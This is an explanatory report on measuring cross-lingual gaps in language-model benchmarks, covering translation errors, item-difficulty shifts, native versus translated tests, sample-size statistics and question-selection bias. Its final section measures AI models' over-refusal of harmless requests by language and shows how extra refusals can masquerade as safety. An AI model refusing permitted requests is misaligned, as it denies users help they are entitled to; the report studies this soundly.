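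Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, examined the collection in three steps. They first looked for missing or misplaced text and found that 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag questions in the main evaluation set had empty answer options in at least one language. Next, they used xCOMET-XXL, a program that estimates translation quality, to score each text from 0 to 1. Finally, they had three language models mark errors in the translations and counted an error only if at least two models marked one of the same type.

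| Test | Questions with a meaning error, per 1,000 | Share of these errors that were major | Questions without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | about 90–250 | 73.9% | 72.6% |
| MMLU | about 150–322 | 81.9% | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 146–303 | 75.4% | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | about 170–347 | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | up to 744 | 87.6% | 19.3% |

The ranges in the second column cover the 20 languages, and the highest figure is for HellaSwag in Latvian. Translations into Danish, Dutch, Swedish, German and French were generally cleaner than those into Baltic and Balkan languages, but quality differed more between tests than between languages. HellaSwag has the longest texts, with medians of 112 to 183 words compared with 27 to 44 for ARC, and longer texts tended to get lower quality scores. Its answer options are often sentence fragments, which DeepL seems to have had trouble translating.

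These differences matter for any comparison between skills. A model could show a larger gap in everyday reasoning than in school science only because DeepL translated HellaSwag worse than ARC.

The error rates are uncertain because models did almost all of the checking. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), compared automatic judges with professional translators on 225 passages in nine languages. Each judge received an F1 score for how closely the words it marked as wrong matched those the translators marked. GPT-5.2 scored 0.55. Mistral Large, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4, the three kinds of model that had judged EU20 in the earlier study, scored 0.23, 0.15 and 0.13.

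Deciding whether a question contains an error is easier than marking the exact words, so the earlier counts may be more accurate than these scores suggest. But the choice of judge matters. In the follow-up's main analysis, which used questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, GPT-5.2 found at least one translation error in 63% of cases, so it passed 37% as free of errors. The majority vote in the earlier study passed between 57% and 73% of the translations in those three tests. The ranking of the tests is more reliable than the rates, because the xCOMET-XXL scores also put ARC at the top and HellaSwag at the bottom.

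The follow-up also estimated how much the errors lowered scores. Eight models answered 651 translated questions and their English originals. The researchers fitted a regression that controlled for the model, the language, the test, any flaw in the English text, and whether the model had solved the question in English. A translation error was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point lower chance of a correct answer, depending on the judge. Among questions the model had solved in English, the difference was 6 to 11 points.

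Some translation errors can lower a model's score by changing the question. A French version of MMLU translated "Wrong" in a question about morality as "Faux", which means factually false. A Slovenian version of GSM8K changed feet to metres, which made the calculation invalid.

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the loss over the whole set is about 63% of 6.76 points, or 4.3 points. This is a correlation, and Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between questions could contribute. For example, complicated sentences may be harder both for DeepL to translate and for a model to understand in a second language. But even half that loss would be larger than Claude Sonnet 4.6's average gap of 1.9 points in high-resource languages on Global-MMLU. The two figures come from different translations and different models, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, they suggest that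 a gap of a few points in a well-resourced European language could come entirely from the test.

Comparisons between models are safer. When the researchers used the regression to predict each model's score without translation errors, the models stayed in almost the same order.

Translation errors can also make a question easier. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), when software translates a question and its answer options separately, it can give the answer away in a language with grammatical gender. The question may end with a feminine article when only one option is a feminine noun. The paper also documents errors in the MMLU translations in two multilingual collections, Global-MMLU and Okapi. Correcting translation errors can therefore widen the gap with English as well as narrow it.

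### Finding questions that changed in difficulty

Educational testers can find suspicious questions from the pattern of answers, without rereading the translations. They look for differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder or easier in one language than overall scores in that language predict. Researchers have used such methods on international school tests, including PISA, to find questions whose difficulty changed in translation.

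In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied the idea to language models. They collected answers from 102 models to MGSM in all 11 languages, and from 103 models to 400 Global MMLU questions in each of seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Their method starts from item response theory, which gives each model an ability *θ* and each question, or item, a difficulty *b*. In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is:

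P = σ(*θ* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The probability of a correct answer is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. The researchers estimated the abilities and difficulties separately for each language, choosing the values that best fitted the pattern of right and wrong answers.

Difficulties from two separate fits are not directly comparable, because only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the probability of a correct answer. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in Swahili would leave those probabilities unchanged. To put both languages on one scale, the researchers needed anchor items, which are questions whose difficulty relative to the rest they assumed translation had not changed. They ranked the questions by difficulty in each language and chose the quarter whose ranks varied least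 between languages. On MGSM this gave 63 anchors and left 187 questions to test.

Suppose the anchors are on average 0.8 units more difficult in Swahili than in English, and another question goes from 0.2 in English to 2.0 in Swahili. The shift for that question is:

Δ*b* = (2.0 − 0.2) − 0.8 = 1.0

The method attributes the 0.8 to the models' lower general level in Swahili and the remaining 1.0 to the question. That 1.0 lowers a 50% chance of answering the question correctly to 27%.

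Each shift is an estimate, so the researchers also had to decide which ones were too large to be chance. If they tested 187 questions at the usual 5% level, about nine would look significant even if none had shifted. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the questions from smallest to largest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a shift at least that large). It then finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/187, and flags the first *k* questions. On average, this keeps false alarms to at most 5% of the flagged questions if the p-values are accurate.

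On MGSM, the researchers flagged an average of 48.3% of the tested questions, ranging from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, with 21.0% in Spanish and 69.1% in Swahili. These percentages cover only the tested questions. If none of the MGSM anchors shifted, the flagged questions make up about 36% of the full test.

A question can be flagged even when its translation is correct. The translation may use a rare word that makes the question harder for the models, or the marking program may misread large numbers in French. Some flagged questions widen the gap and others narrow it, so the total gap can still be accurate when many questions are flagged. But they can distort the gap for a small category, where a few unusual questions count for more.

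The researchers used Kendall's *W* to measure how far the languages agreed on the order of difficulty. *W* is 1 if every language has the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.647 for science, including medicine, and 0.564 for other subjects, so agreement appeared higher in science. Dhar and colleagues suggest that mathematical and factual content changes less in translation than content that depends on culture or nuance.

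Yet science, technology, engineering and mathematics together had the highest share of flagged questions of any subject group, at 45.1%, compared with 25.9% in medicine and 23.5% in the humanities. This is compatible with the higher concordance of science questions, which means only that they kept their order of difficulty better. Questions whose difficulties are far apart can shift considerably and still stay in much the same order.

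All these shifts depend on the anchors. Suppose poor translation had made the Swahili anchors 0.5 units harder. Only 0.3 of the 0.8 units in the example would then reflect the models' general level, and the question's true shift would be 1.5 instead of 1.0. A question that had not shifted would appear 0.5 units easier in Swahili and might be flagged.

A more serious problem would arise if translation made every Swahili question 0.5 units harder. The calculated shifts would be the same as if the translation were perfect, and the extra difficulty would look like lower ability in the models. Choosing anchors with stable ranks wouldn't help, because questions that all become harder by the same amount keep their ranks. The method can find questions that behave unusually, but it can't show whether a loss common to all questions comes from the models or from the translation. Bilingual reviewers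 could check the anchors, which would take less work than checking the whole test.

### Translated tests and native tests

Even a perfect translation keeps the content of the original. A Swahili version of MMLU still has questions about US law and US history, so Global MMLU labels some of its questions as culturally sensitive. A native test can instead cover what speakers of the language learn at school or need in daily life, but its scores can't be compared directly with English scores.

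*INCLUDE* (2024) is one of the largest native tests, with 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 examinations in 52 countries. In the original study, 15 models' scores on regional subjects varied widely between its 44 languages. It is hard to know how much of this variation comes from the models, because the mix of subjects differs between languages and the examinations were never meant to be equally difficult.

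*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) combines the two designs. The researchers took paragraphs from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages, kept those on local topics, and had native speakers write 500 questions per language. Translators then put the questions from the other 30 languages into English, and the English questions into those 30 languages. The researchers could therefore compare the same local question in two languages, and compare local questions with ones translated from another language.

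On the local questions, the usual gap reversed. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored an average of 6.1 points higher when questions were in the language of the place they were about than when the same questions were in English. The difference was 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, and the pattern did not hold for Hindi, where models did better on the English versions of the questions. Which language gets the higher score can therefore depend on where the questions come from.

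Marking also affected the comparison between languages in this study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to do 24.2 points better in the local languages than in English because the marking program could not read the form of its English answers. It scored only 4.8% on the original English questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev left the model out of their analysis of how knowledge transfers between languages.

Imported questions could also misrepresent how well a model performs in a particular language. GPT-4o's scores on local and imported questions differed by up to 22 points in some languages, although the differences nearly cancelled out over all 30. The models ranked in the same order on both kinds of question. A developer could therefore use imported questions to choose between models, but might pick the wrong languages to improve with them.

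*MultiLoKo* tests the effect of machine translation more directly, because it has human and machine translations of the same English questions. Every model scored lower on average with the machine translations. For the three best models, the average drop was between 4.4 and 5.8 points, close to the 4.3 points estimated from the regression on EU20. The drop could exceed 20 points in some languages, but in others the machine translations gave higher scores.

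*Global PIQA* has separate native and translated parts. For the native part, researchers who speak the languages wrote or collected 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties. These questions are about everyday life, often about local food, customs or objects. The translated part has 103 questions, written in English with as little cultural content as possible. Gemini models translated them into 131 varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations.

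Checking the translations did not remove the gaps between languages. On the translated part, Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the study, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. Even the best commercial model scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. The three languages whose machine translations needed the most correction, Ekpeye, Idoma and Urhobo, were also among the lowest-scoring. Current models may both write and understand these languages poorly, though errors that remained after correction could also have lowered the scores.

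The hardest languages often differ between the two parts. The next table gives the highest score any model achieved in each language. The translated questions have four options and the native ones have two, so the last two columns adjust for guessing. They give the best model's improvement over chance as a share of the maximum possible improvement.

| Language | Translated | Native | Translated, adjusted | Native, adjusted |
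|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |

In Lingala, the best model did well on translated questions but much worse on native ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that models know the language better than the culture. The pattern was reversed in Isoko. The paper notes that both results could also be explained by differences in difficulty between the questions written by each language's question writers. With only about 100 questions, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about ±9 points. The drop in Lingala is too large for that margin to explain, but smaller differences between languages may be due to chance.

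For some purposes, a translated test can still replace a native one. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, roughly the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing questions, *τ* was 0.89, so the two tests agreed on about 19 of every 20 pairs. For *INCLUDE*, it was 0.87 in Lithuanian and 0.72 in Estonian. It fell to 0.51, or agreement on about three pairs in four, for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events.

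Strong models tend to do well on any test, so scores on two tests can agree somewhat even if the tests measure different things. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict the native one after accounting for a model's size and its reading score in the language. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons, including Skolprov and the Lithuanian part of *INCLUDE*. The evidence was weaker for the Estonian part and the Danish citizenship test. For SwedishFacts, the translated score did not significantly improve the prediction. That may be because MMLU contains so little about Sweden, or because SwedishFacts is the only one of these tests in which models have to write an answer instead of choosing one. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

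## Comparing gaps between subjects and skills

A model that loses 6 points overall in another language rarely loses exactly 6 in every subject. The category gap is the cross-lingual gap on the questions of one category, such as law, physics or reading comprehension. If category *k* has *n*ₖ questions, and the model gets *b*ₖ of them right only in English and *c*ₖ right only in the target language, then:

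category gap *g*ₖ = (*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ) / *n*ₖ

A claim that the gap is larger in law than in physics is about the difference between two category gaps:

*D* = *g*(law) − *g*(physics)

Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 70% in Swahili on law, and 90% in English and 86% in Swahili on physics. The category gaps are 10 and 4 points, so *D* is 6 points. The Swahili scores alone differ by 16 points between the subjects, but 10 of those points also appear in English, because the law questions are harder for the model in both languages.

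Scores by subject in a single language are weak evidence of how the gap with English varies by subject. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of 26 subject areas in Urdu, reports that capable models do better in science and mathematics than in the humanities, and that Urdu literature is especially difficult. Weak models show little difference between the two groups, mainly because they are close to guessing in both. Similarly, the gap between English and another language in a subject can look small because a model is close to guessing in both languages.

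### How many questions a category needs

In the earlier example of 400 questions, the model got 40 right only in English and 16 only in the target language, a gap of 6.0 points with an interval of 2.4 to 9.6. If the questions fall evenly into six categories of about 67, each with the same pattern of answers, the standard error in each category is √(0.1364/67), or about 4.5 points, and the interval runs from −2.8 to 14.8. The gap is clear on the whole test, but each category has too few questions to distinguish it from zero.

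Differences between categories are even less certain. Because the two categories contain different questions, the variances of their gaps add up. The standard error of *D* is √2 × 4.5, or 6.4 points, which gives a margin of about ±12.5. To bring the margin down to ±5 points, each category needs:

*n* = 2 × 0.1364 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 420 questions

Six categories would take about 2,500 questions. Detecting a true 5-point difference 80% of the time would take about 860 questions per category, or about 5,200 in total.

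A common mistake is to conclude that the gaps in two categories differ because one is statistically distinguishable from zero and the other isn't. Suppose the gap is 10 points in law and 4 in physics, each with a margin of ±8.8. The interval for law excludes zero and the interval for physics includes it, but the difference between the two gaps is 6 ± 12.5 points. The gap could therefore be the same in both subjects or larger in physics.

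Researchers should also fix the categories before they see the results. Otherwise they can keep dividing the test until some category happens to have a striking gap. Once they have the results, they should match the answers to each question across languages, calculate each category's gap with its confidence interval, and test whether the gaps differ between categories. Six categories make 15 pairs to compare, so they also have to correct for the number of tests, as Dhar and colleagues did.

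The Holm correction is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg method. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. Publishing *n*ₖ, *b*ₖ and *c*ₖ for every category lets readers check the calculation.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) followed most of this procedure to compare Persian with English on 433 questions in electrical and computer engineering. One bilingual engineer translated the questions and another checked the translations.

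| Model | Right only in English | Right only in Persian | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34 | 28 | 1.4 | −2.2 to 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 29 | 0.2 | −3.3 to 3.7 |
| Grok 4 | 48 | 37 | 2.5 | −1.6 to 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 38 | −0.2 | −4.2 to 3.7 |

Each gap was tested with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that a model got right in one language and wrong in the other. If the language made no difference, the model would be equally likely to get each of these questions right in either language. A split at least as uneven as GPT-5's 34 to 28 would then happen by chance about half the time (*p* = 0.53).

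A high p-value doesn't show that two scores are equal, since a small test can produce one even when the scores differ. The researchers chose a margin of 5 points in advance and called the languages equivalent only if the 90% interval lay entirely within it. Three models met this standard, but Grok 4 didn't because its interval reached 6.0 points.

The 13 subject areas had only 19 to 50 questions each. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad estimated the uncertainty of a subject's score at about ±10 to 15 points and did not test differences between subjects. At GPT-5's rate of disagreement between languages, a subject would need about 150 questions to show that its gap is within 5 points of zero, even if the observed gap were exactly zero.

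Web search may also explain their small overall gaps. They used the models through Perplexity, a search service, and left its web search on. If the models looked up some of the answers, this could have hidden a difference between languages.

### When only the mix of questions changes

The overall gap is the average of the category gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each. It can therefore change without any change in the model. Take the model with a gap of 10 points in law and 4 in physics:

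| Law questions | Physics questions | Overall gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 200 | 7.0 |
| 300 | 100 | 8.5 |

A researcher comparing two tests can remove this effect by standardisation, which means calculating the gap in each category and then averaging the gaps with the same weights for both tests. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test with images, applies this method within Korean, comparing questions specific to Korea with other questions. One Qwen model scored 13.5 points lower on the Korea-specific questions, and standardising by discipline changed that gap by less than 0.1 points, so the mix of disciplines explained almost none of it. The gap varied widely by discipline, from 37.5 points in law and ethics to 0.3 in engineering.

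As with *INCLUDE*, the mix of subjects in a native test can differ between languages. For *SeaExam and SeaBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 5,451 school exam questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. The Indonesian set has no social science questions, and the Vietnamese set has only 57 in the humanities, compared with 729 in the Thai set. A model with the same subject scores in all three languages (50% in science and mathematics, 60% in the humanities and 70% in social science) would average 54.0% in Indonesian, 59.5% in Vietnamese and 61.0% in Thai.

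Differences in question format can also look like differences between subjects. In the Iranian study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.2 points lower in electrical engineering than in computer engineering. But 61% of the electrical engineering questions depended on a figure, compared with 23% in computer engineering. On questions without figures, all four models scored between 80% and 87% in both fields, so the apparent weakness in electrical engineering was mostly difficulty reading figures.

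### Culturally sensitive questions

Global MMLU also classifies questions from every subject as culturally sensitive or culturally neutral, which the paper calls "agnostic". Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and had at least three people read each one in English. The 200 annotators marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators marked the same kind of knowledge as required, and as neutral otherwise.

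| Subject group | Questions labelled | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 34.7% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64.0% |
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68.0% |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 27.8% |

The paper's text gives 30 sensitive questions in science, but only 23 is consistent with the total of 792. Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the culture labels, and almost three-quarters of the questions with a country label concern the United States. All the questions in the moral scenarios subject are sensitive because their instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

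The mix of subjects could produce a larger gap on the sensitive questions even if culture had no effect. Suppose a model's gap is 3 points in science, medicine and business and 9 points in the other three groups, for sensitive and neutral questions alike. With the counts in the table, its overall gap would be 4.9 points on the neutral questions and 8.4 on the sensitive ones. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would have to compare sensitive and neutral questions within the same subject.

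Singh and colleagues tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and found that they scored higher on average on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones. Large open models, for example, averaged 66.8% and 61.6% respectively. The researchers attribute the difference to the subject mix, since models did better in the humanities and social sciences than in science and medicine.

The order reversed on Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, where models did better on the neutral questions. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the two kinds. But equal numbers can't reverse the order on their own, because each average uses only one kind of question. The selection of questions, languages or models must also have changed. The Lite results cover 15 languages and only seven of the models.

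Singh and colleagues also ranked the models in each language on all 2,850 questions, then on the culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions separately. Compared with the full ranking, there were an average of 3.4 rank changes on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that cultural knowledge affects the rankings. Some of this difference comes from the sizes of the two sets. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The sensitive set is also less than half as large as the neutral one, so chance affects its rankings more.

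Comparing culturally sensitive and neutral questions directly avoids the overlap. In their study of Nordic and Baltic languages, Thellmann and colleagues found that 29 models ranked in almost the same order on sensitive and neutral questions from translated MMLU. Kendall's *τ* was 0.91 to 0.94, so the two rankings agreed on more than 19 of every 20 pairs of models. But the models ranged from under 2 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and models that differ so much in ability are easy to rank on any test. Culture could still affect the order of models that are similar in ability.

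The labels are uncertain. When Thellmann and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 217 questions from Global MMLU Lite, it agreed with the human labels on 73.3% and identified only 61.7% of those that humans had labeled sensitive. Human annotators also disagree with each other. On questions from native tests, three annotators were unanimous on 91% in Estonian but only 65% in Norwegian. Wrong labels make the two groups more alike, which tends to hide a real difference between them.

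The gap remains when culturally sensitive questions are removed. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) estimated the ability of a range of models on neutral questions in 13 languages and found no case in which ability was higher in the local language than in English. The deficit averaged 0.79 on the study's ability scale, but was smaller in French (0.37) and Chinese (0.44), which both have large amounts of text.

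For recent models, the gap in major European languages is small even when half the questions are culturally sensitive. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 500 Global MMLU questions, 250 of them culturally sensitive. The models averaged 89.2% accuracy in English, 87.7% in Spanish and 86.2% in German, gaps of 1.5 and 3.0 points. About 28% of the questions in a random sample of MMLU are culturally sensitive, so the gaps might differ slightly on the usual mix.

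### Subjects in MMLU-ProX and newer tests

*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that could support comparisons between subjects. It has 11,829 questions in 14 disciplines, translated into 28 languages. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten answer options. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated them and revised its own work, other models checked the results, and professional translators rated samples in 15 languages.

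The researchers tested 36 models, which are now old. Three of the strongest had these gaps:

| Model | English score | Hindi gap | Swahili gap | Yoruba gap | Wolof gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 2.0 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 5.3 | 7.9 | 26.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80.7% | 2.0 | 9.9 | 31.4 | 43.8 |

Current models have probably closed much of this, judging by Claude Fable 5.2's scores on the easier Global-MMLU.

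The results tables in *MMLU-ProX* give one score for each model and language, with no breakdown by subject. The full test has enough questions for one, with an average of 840 per discipline. If the answers varied as in the 400-question example, the margin on the difference between two category gaps would be about ±3.5 points. The lite version has only 42 questions per discipline, so its margin would be almost ±16 points. Xuan and colleagues found that models' scores on the two versions differed by an average of only 1.14 points, but that figure is for overall scores across all disciplines.

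To check the translations, the translators rated 20 questions from every discipline. Only law in Yoruba scored low enough for the researchers to translate the whole discipline again. Without that check, poor translation could have made the models look weaker at law in Yoruba than they were.

Using only part of a test also limits what the measured gap describes. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses just five subjects from the lite version: mathematics, physics, chemistry, computer science and engineering. These subjects suit a study of reasoning, but the gaps measured on them may not apply to history or law.

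Some evidence suggests that gaps are smaller in technical subjects. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers, using a professionally translated MMLU. The judges' accuracy varied least between languages in mathematics and engineering, and most in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. This fits Dhar and colleagues' finding that science questions keep their order of difficulty better in translation. However, judging an answer is a different task from producing one, and a model can be near its ceiling in one subject but not in another. The gap can also vary within a single skill, as da Silva and Eicher found when they compared types of reading question.

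*HealMed* (2026) gave 14 models medical questions in nine languages, and average accuracy was lower in all eight translated languages than in English. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B scored 21.7 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, which are better resourced and include English. On *MMLU-ProX*, the same model's average scores for these two groups differ by 17.7 points.

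The gap is 4 points larger on *HealMed* than on *MMLU-ProX*, but medicine may not be the reason, because the tests also have different questions, translations and formats. *HealMed* includes tasks in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another, while *MMLU-ProX* has only multiple-choice questions. Researchers would need to compare medicine with other disciplines within one test to separate the effect of the subject from these differences.

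### Fifty questions in Kazakh and Mongolian

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compared eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. The questions come in five groups of ten: general facts, reasoning, technical knowledge, Kazakh culture and Mongolian culture. People wrote all three versions without machine translation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an answer sheet to grade each answer from 0 to 2 for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

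The average score was 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian. The gaps of 13.8 and 16.7 points depend heavily on one model, Aya Expanse, which scored 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. It often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz, a related language. The other seven models had average gaps of about 6.3 and 8.0 points, which are a better guide to what their users could expect.

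The study reports no scores for the five groups of questions, and groups of ten would be too small to compare. If answers were scored only as right or wrong and varied as in the 400-question example, one model's gap in a group would have a margin of error of about ±23 points. Testing eight models on the same ten questions gives less information than testing them on 80 different questions, because an unusually hard or badly worded question can affect all the models at once.

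The paper breaks the score down by accuracy, fluency and completeness. The gaps between English and Kazakh are 13.0, 11.0 and 17.5 points respectively. Beibitkhan argues that fluency falls far less than accuracy, so readers may trust answers that sound natural but are wrong. That danger is real, but a difference of 2 points on 50 questions is weak evidence for it. The difference is slightly larger in Mongolian, at 3.3 points. Completeness falls most in both languages, perhaps because the answers are much shorter, averaging 128 words in Kazakh and 237 in English.

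### Questions chosen because models fail them

*New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* (2025), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports one of the largest published gaps. Ten models scored nearly 100% in English on a set of bilingual questions, but their accuracy fell by more than 50% on average in the other 16 languages. Even in Chinese, the average drop was almost 60%.

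The figures are so extreme because the underlying paper, *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), set out to find questions that models answer correctly in English and incorrectly in another language. The researchers had GPT-4o translate English questions from five existing tests. GPT-4o-mini then added distracting sentences related to a wrong answer, and Google Translate translated these additions into the target language. In one example, a passage about London was added to a question whose answer is Auckland.

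Five models answered each altered question in both languages, and the researchers calculated:

selection score = (share of models right in English)² − (share right in the target language)

A question needed a score above 0.8 to be kept. With five models, all five had to answer correctly in English and incorrectly in the target language. If all five were right in English but one was also right in the target language, the score was 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which was not enough. Questions that fell short could go through further rounds of alteration.

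So the near-perfect English scores and the large drop are largely a result of how the questions were selected. In the 400-question example, the model got 40 questions right only in English. On a test of just those 40, it would score 100% in English and 0% in the target language, a gap of 100 points instead of 6. On a test of the 16 questions it got right only in the target language, the gap would be −100 points.

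Selecting questions by their results can create an apparent gap between languages when the model is equally good in both. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly in either language, and its results in the two languages are independent. It will be right in English and wrong in the other language on about 16% of the questions. A researcher who kept only those questions would record a gap of 100 percentage points. If the model answered them again, it would score about 80% in both languages.

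Luck of this kind does not fully explain Xu and colleagues' results. Five models had to fail together, and models that took no part in the selection also did worse in the target languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not used in the selection, lost more than 20 points in most languages. The test therefore found weaknesses that several models share. But the drop was measured only on questions that survived the search, and the gap on ordinary questions may be much smaller.

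Two of the paper's experiments support this reading. When the researchers only translated the questions, without adding distracting text, no question qualified in Chinese, Japanese, French or German. In the other experiment, they repeated the Chinese search using GPT-4o in place of two of the five models that select questions. GPT-4o's drop in Chinese grew from nearly 30 points to 58, although the model had not changed. Five of the ten models in the published results had helped select the questions, so their scores are biased in the same way.

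Mistranslations are another concern, because a question whose meaning has changed is likely to make all five models fail. The researchers had four computer science students use translation tools to check 100 selected questions in each language. The students judged that the answer still matched the English one in 100% of the Spanish questions but only 88% of the Amharic ones.

The selection also undermines the results by subject. MBZUAI reports that models did worse on science and technology questions in Amharic, Arabic and Yoruba. In the paper's figures, 62% of the selected questions in Amharic were about science and technology, compared with 24% in Spanish. These shares alone don't show that models did worse on that subject, because they also depend on how many of the original questions covered it. If 60% of the original questions had been about science, a 62% share of the failures would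 be unremarkable.

The researchers drew equally from five tests. Two of them, ARC and SciQ, consist of science questions, and MMLU added more, so at least 40% of the starting questions were about science, close to the 45% average among the selected ones. To compare subjects, the researchers would need to report how many questions on each subject entered the search in each language and how many were selected.

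## Differences in refusals and safety by type of harm

A physics question has the same right answer in every language, so one score per language is enough to calculate a gap. Measuring safety takes two scores per language, because a model should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, including those on sensitive subjects.

The safe response rate is the percentage of harmful requests to which a model responds without helping to cause the harm, either by refusing or by steering the user towards something safer. The over-refusal rate is the percentage of harmless requests that it refuses. Each rate has its own gap:

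safety gap = safe response rate in English − safe response rate in the target language

over-refusal gap = over-refusal rate in the target language − over-refusal rate in English

The second subtraction reverses the order of the two languages because a lower over-refusal rate is better, so both gaps are positive when the model does better in English.

The safety gap alone can be misleading. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests in each language. In the target language, it behaves as it does in English, except that it also refuses a random 10% of the requests it would have answered in English.

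| | English | Target language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 900 | 910 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 | 118 |

Random refusals involve no judgment about whether a request is harmful, yet they make the model look safer in the target language, with a safety gap of −1.0 points. Only the over-refusal gap, at 9.8 points, shows that the model also refuses more harmless requests in that language.

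A model can be more cautious in one language than in another, which raises both its rate of safe responses to harmful requests and its rate of refusing harmless ones. Instructions can have the same effect. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, the model gave safe responses to 96.65% of harmful requests and refused 0.59% of harmless ones. With the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, the figures rose to 99.20% and 1.54%.

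### Seven languages in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published both rates by language for five models in its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The requests covered 15 topics from the company's usage policy. The table has the results for three of the models.

| Language | Opus 4.6, safe | Opus 4.6, over-refused | Sonnet 4.6, safe | Sonnet 4.6, over-refused | Sonnet 4.5, safe | Sonnet 4.5, over-refused |
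|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.10% | 0.35% | 99.39% | 0.21% | 98.58% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.08% | 99.50% | 0.45% | 98.13% | 0.06% |
| Chinese | 99.63% | 0.52% | 99.29% | 0.34% | 97.27% | 0.13% |
| French | 99.71% | 0.51% | 99.28% | 0.24% | 98.41% | 0.09% |
| Hindi | 99.77% | 1.03% | 99.80% | 0.94% | 97.87% | 0.13% |
| Korean | 99.71% | 0.80% | 99.31% | 0.43% | 97.02% | 0.07% |
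| Russian | 99.60% | 0.33% | 99.10% | 0.25% | 97.98% | 0.05% |

Claude Opus 4.6 responded safely more often in Arabic than in English (a safety gap of −0.77 points) but also refused more harmless requests (an over-refusal gap of 0.73 points), which suggests that it is more cautious in Arabic. Its results in Hindi are similar. In Russian, the model also responded safely more often than in English but refused slightly fewer harmless requests, which extra caution alone can't explain.

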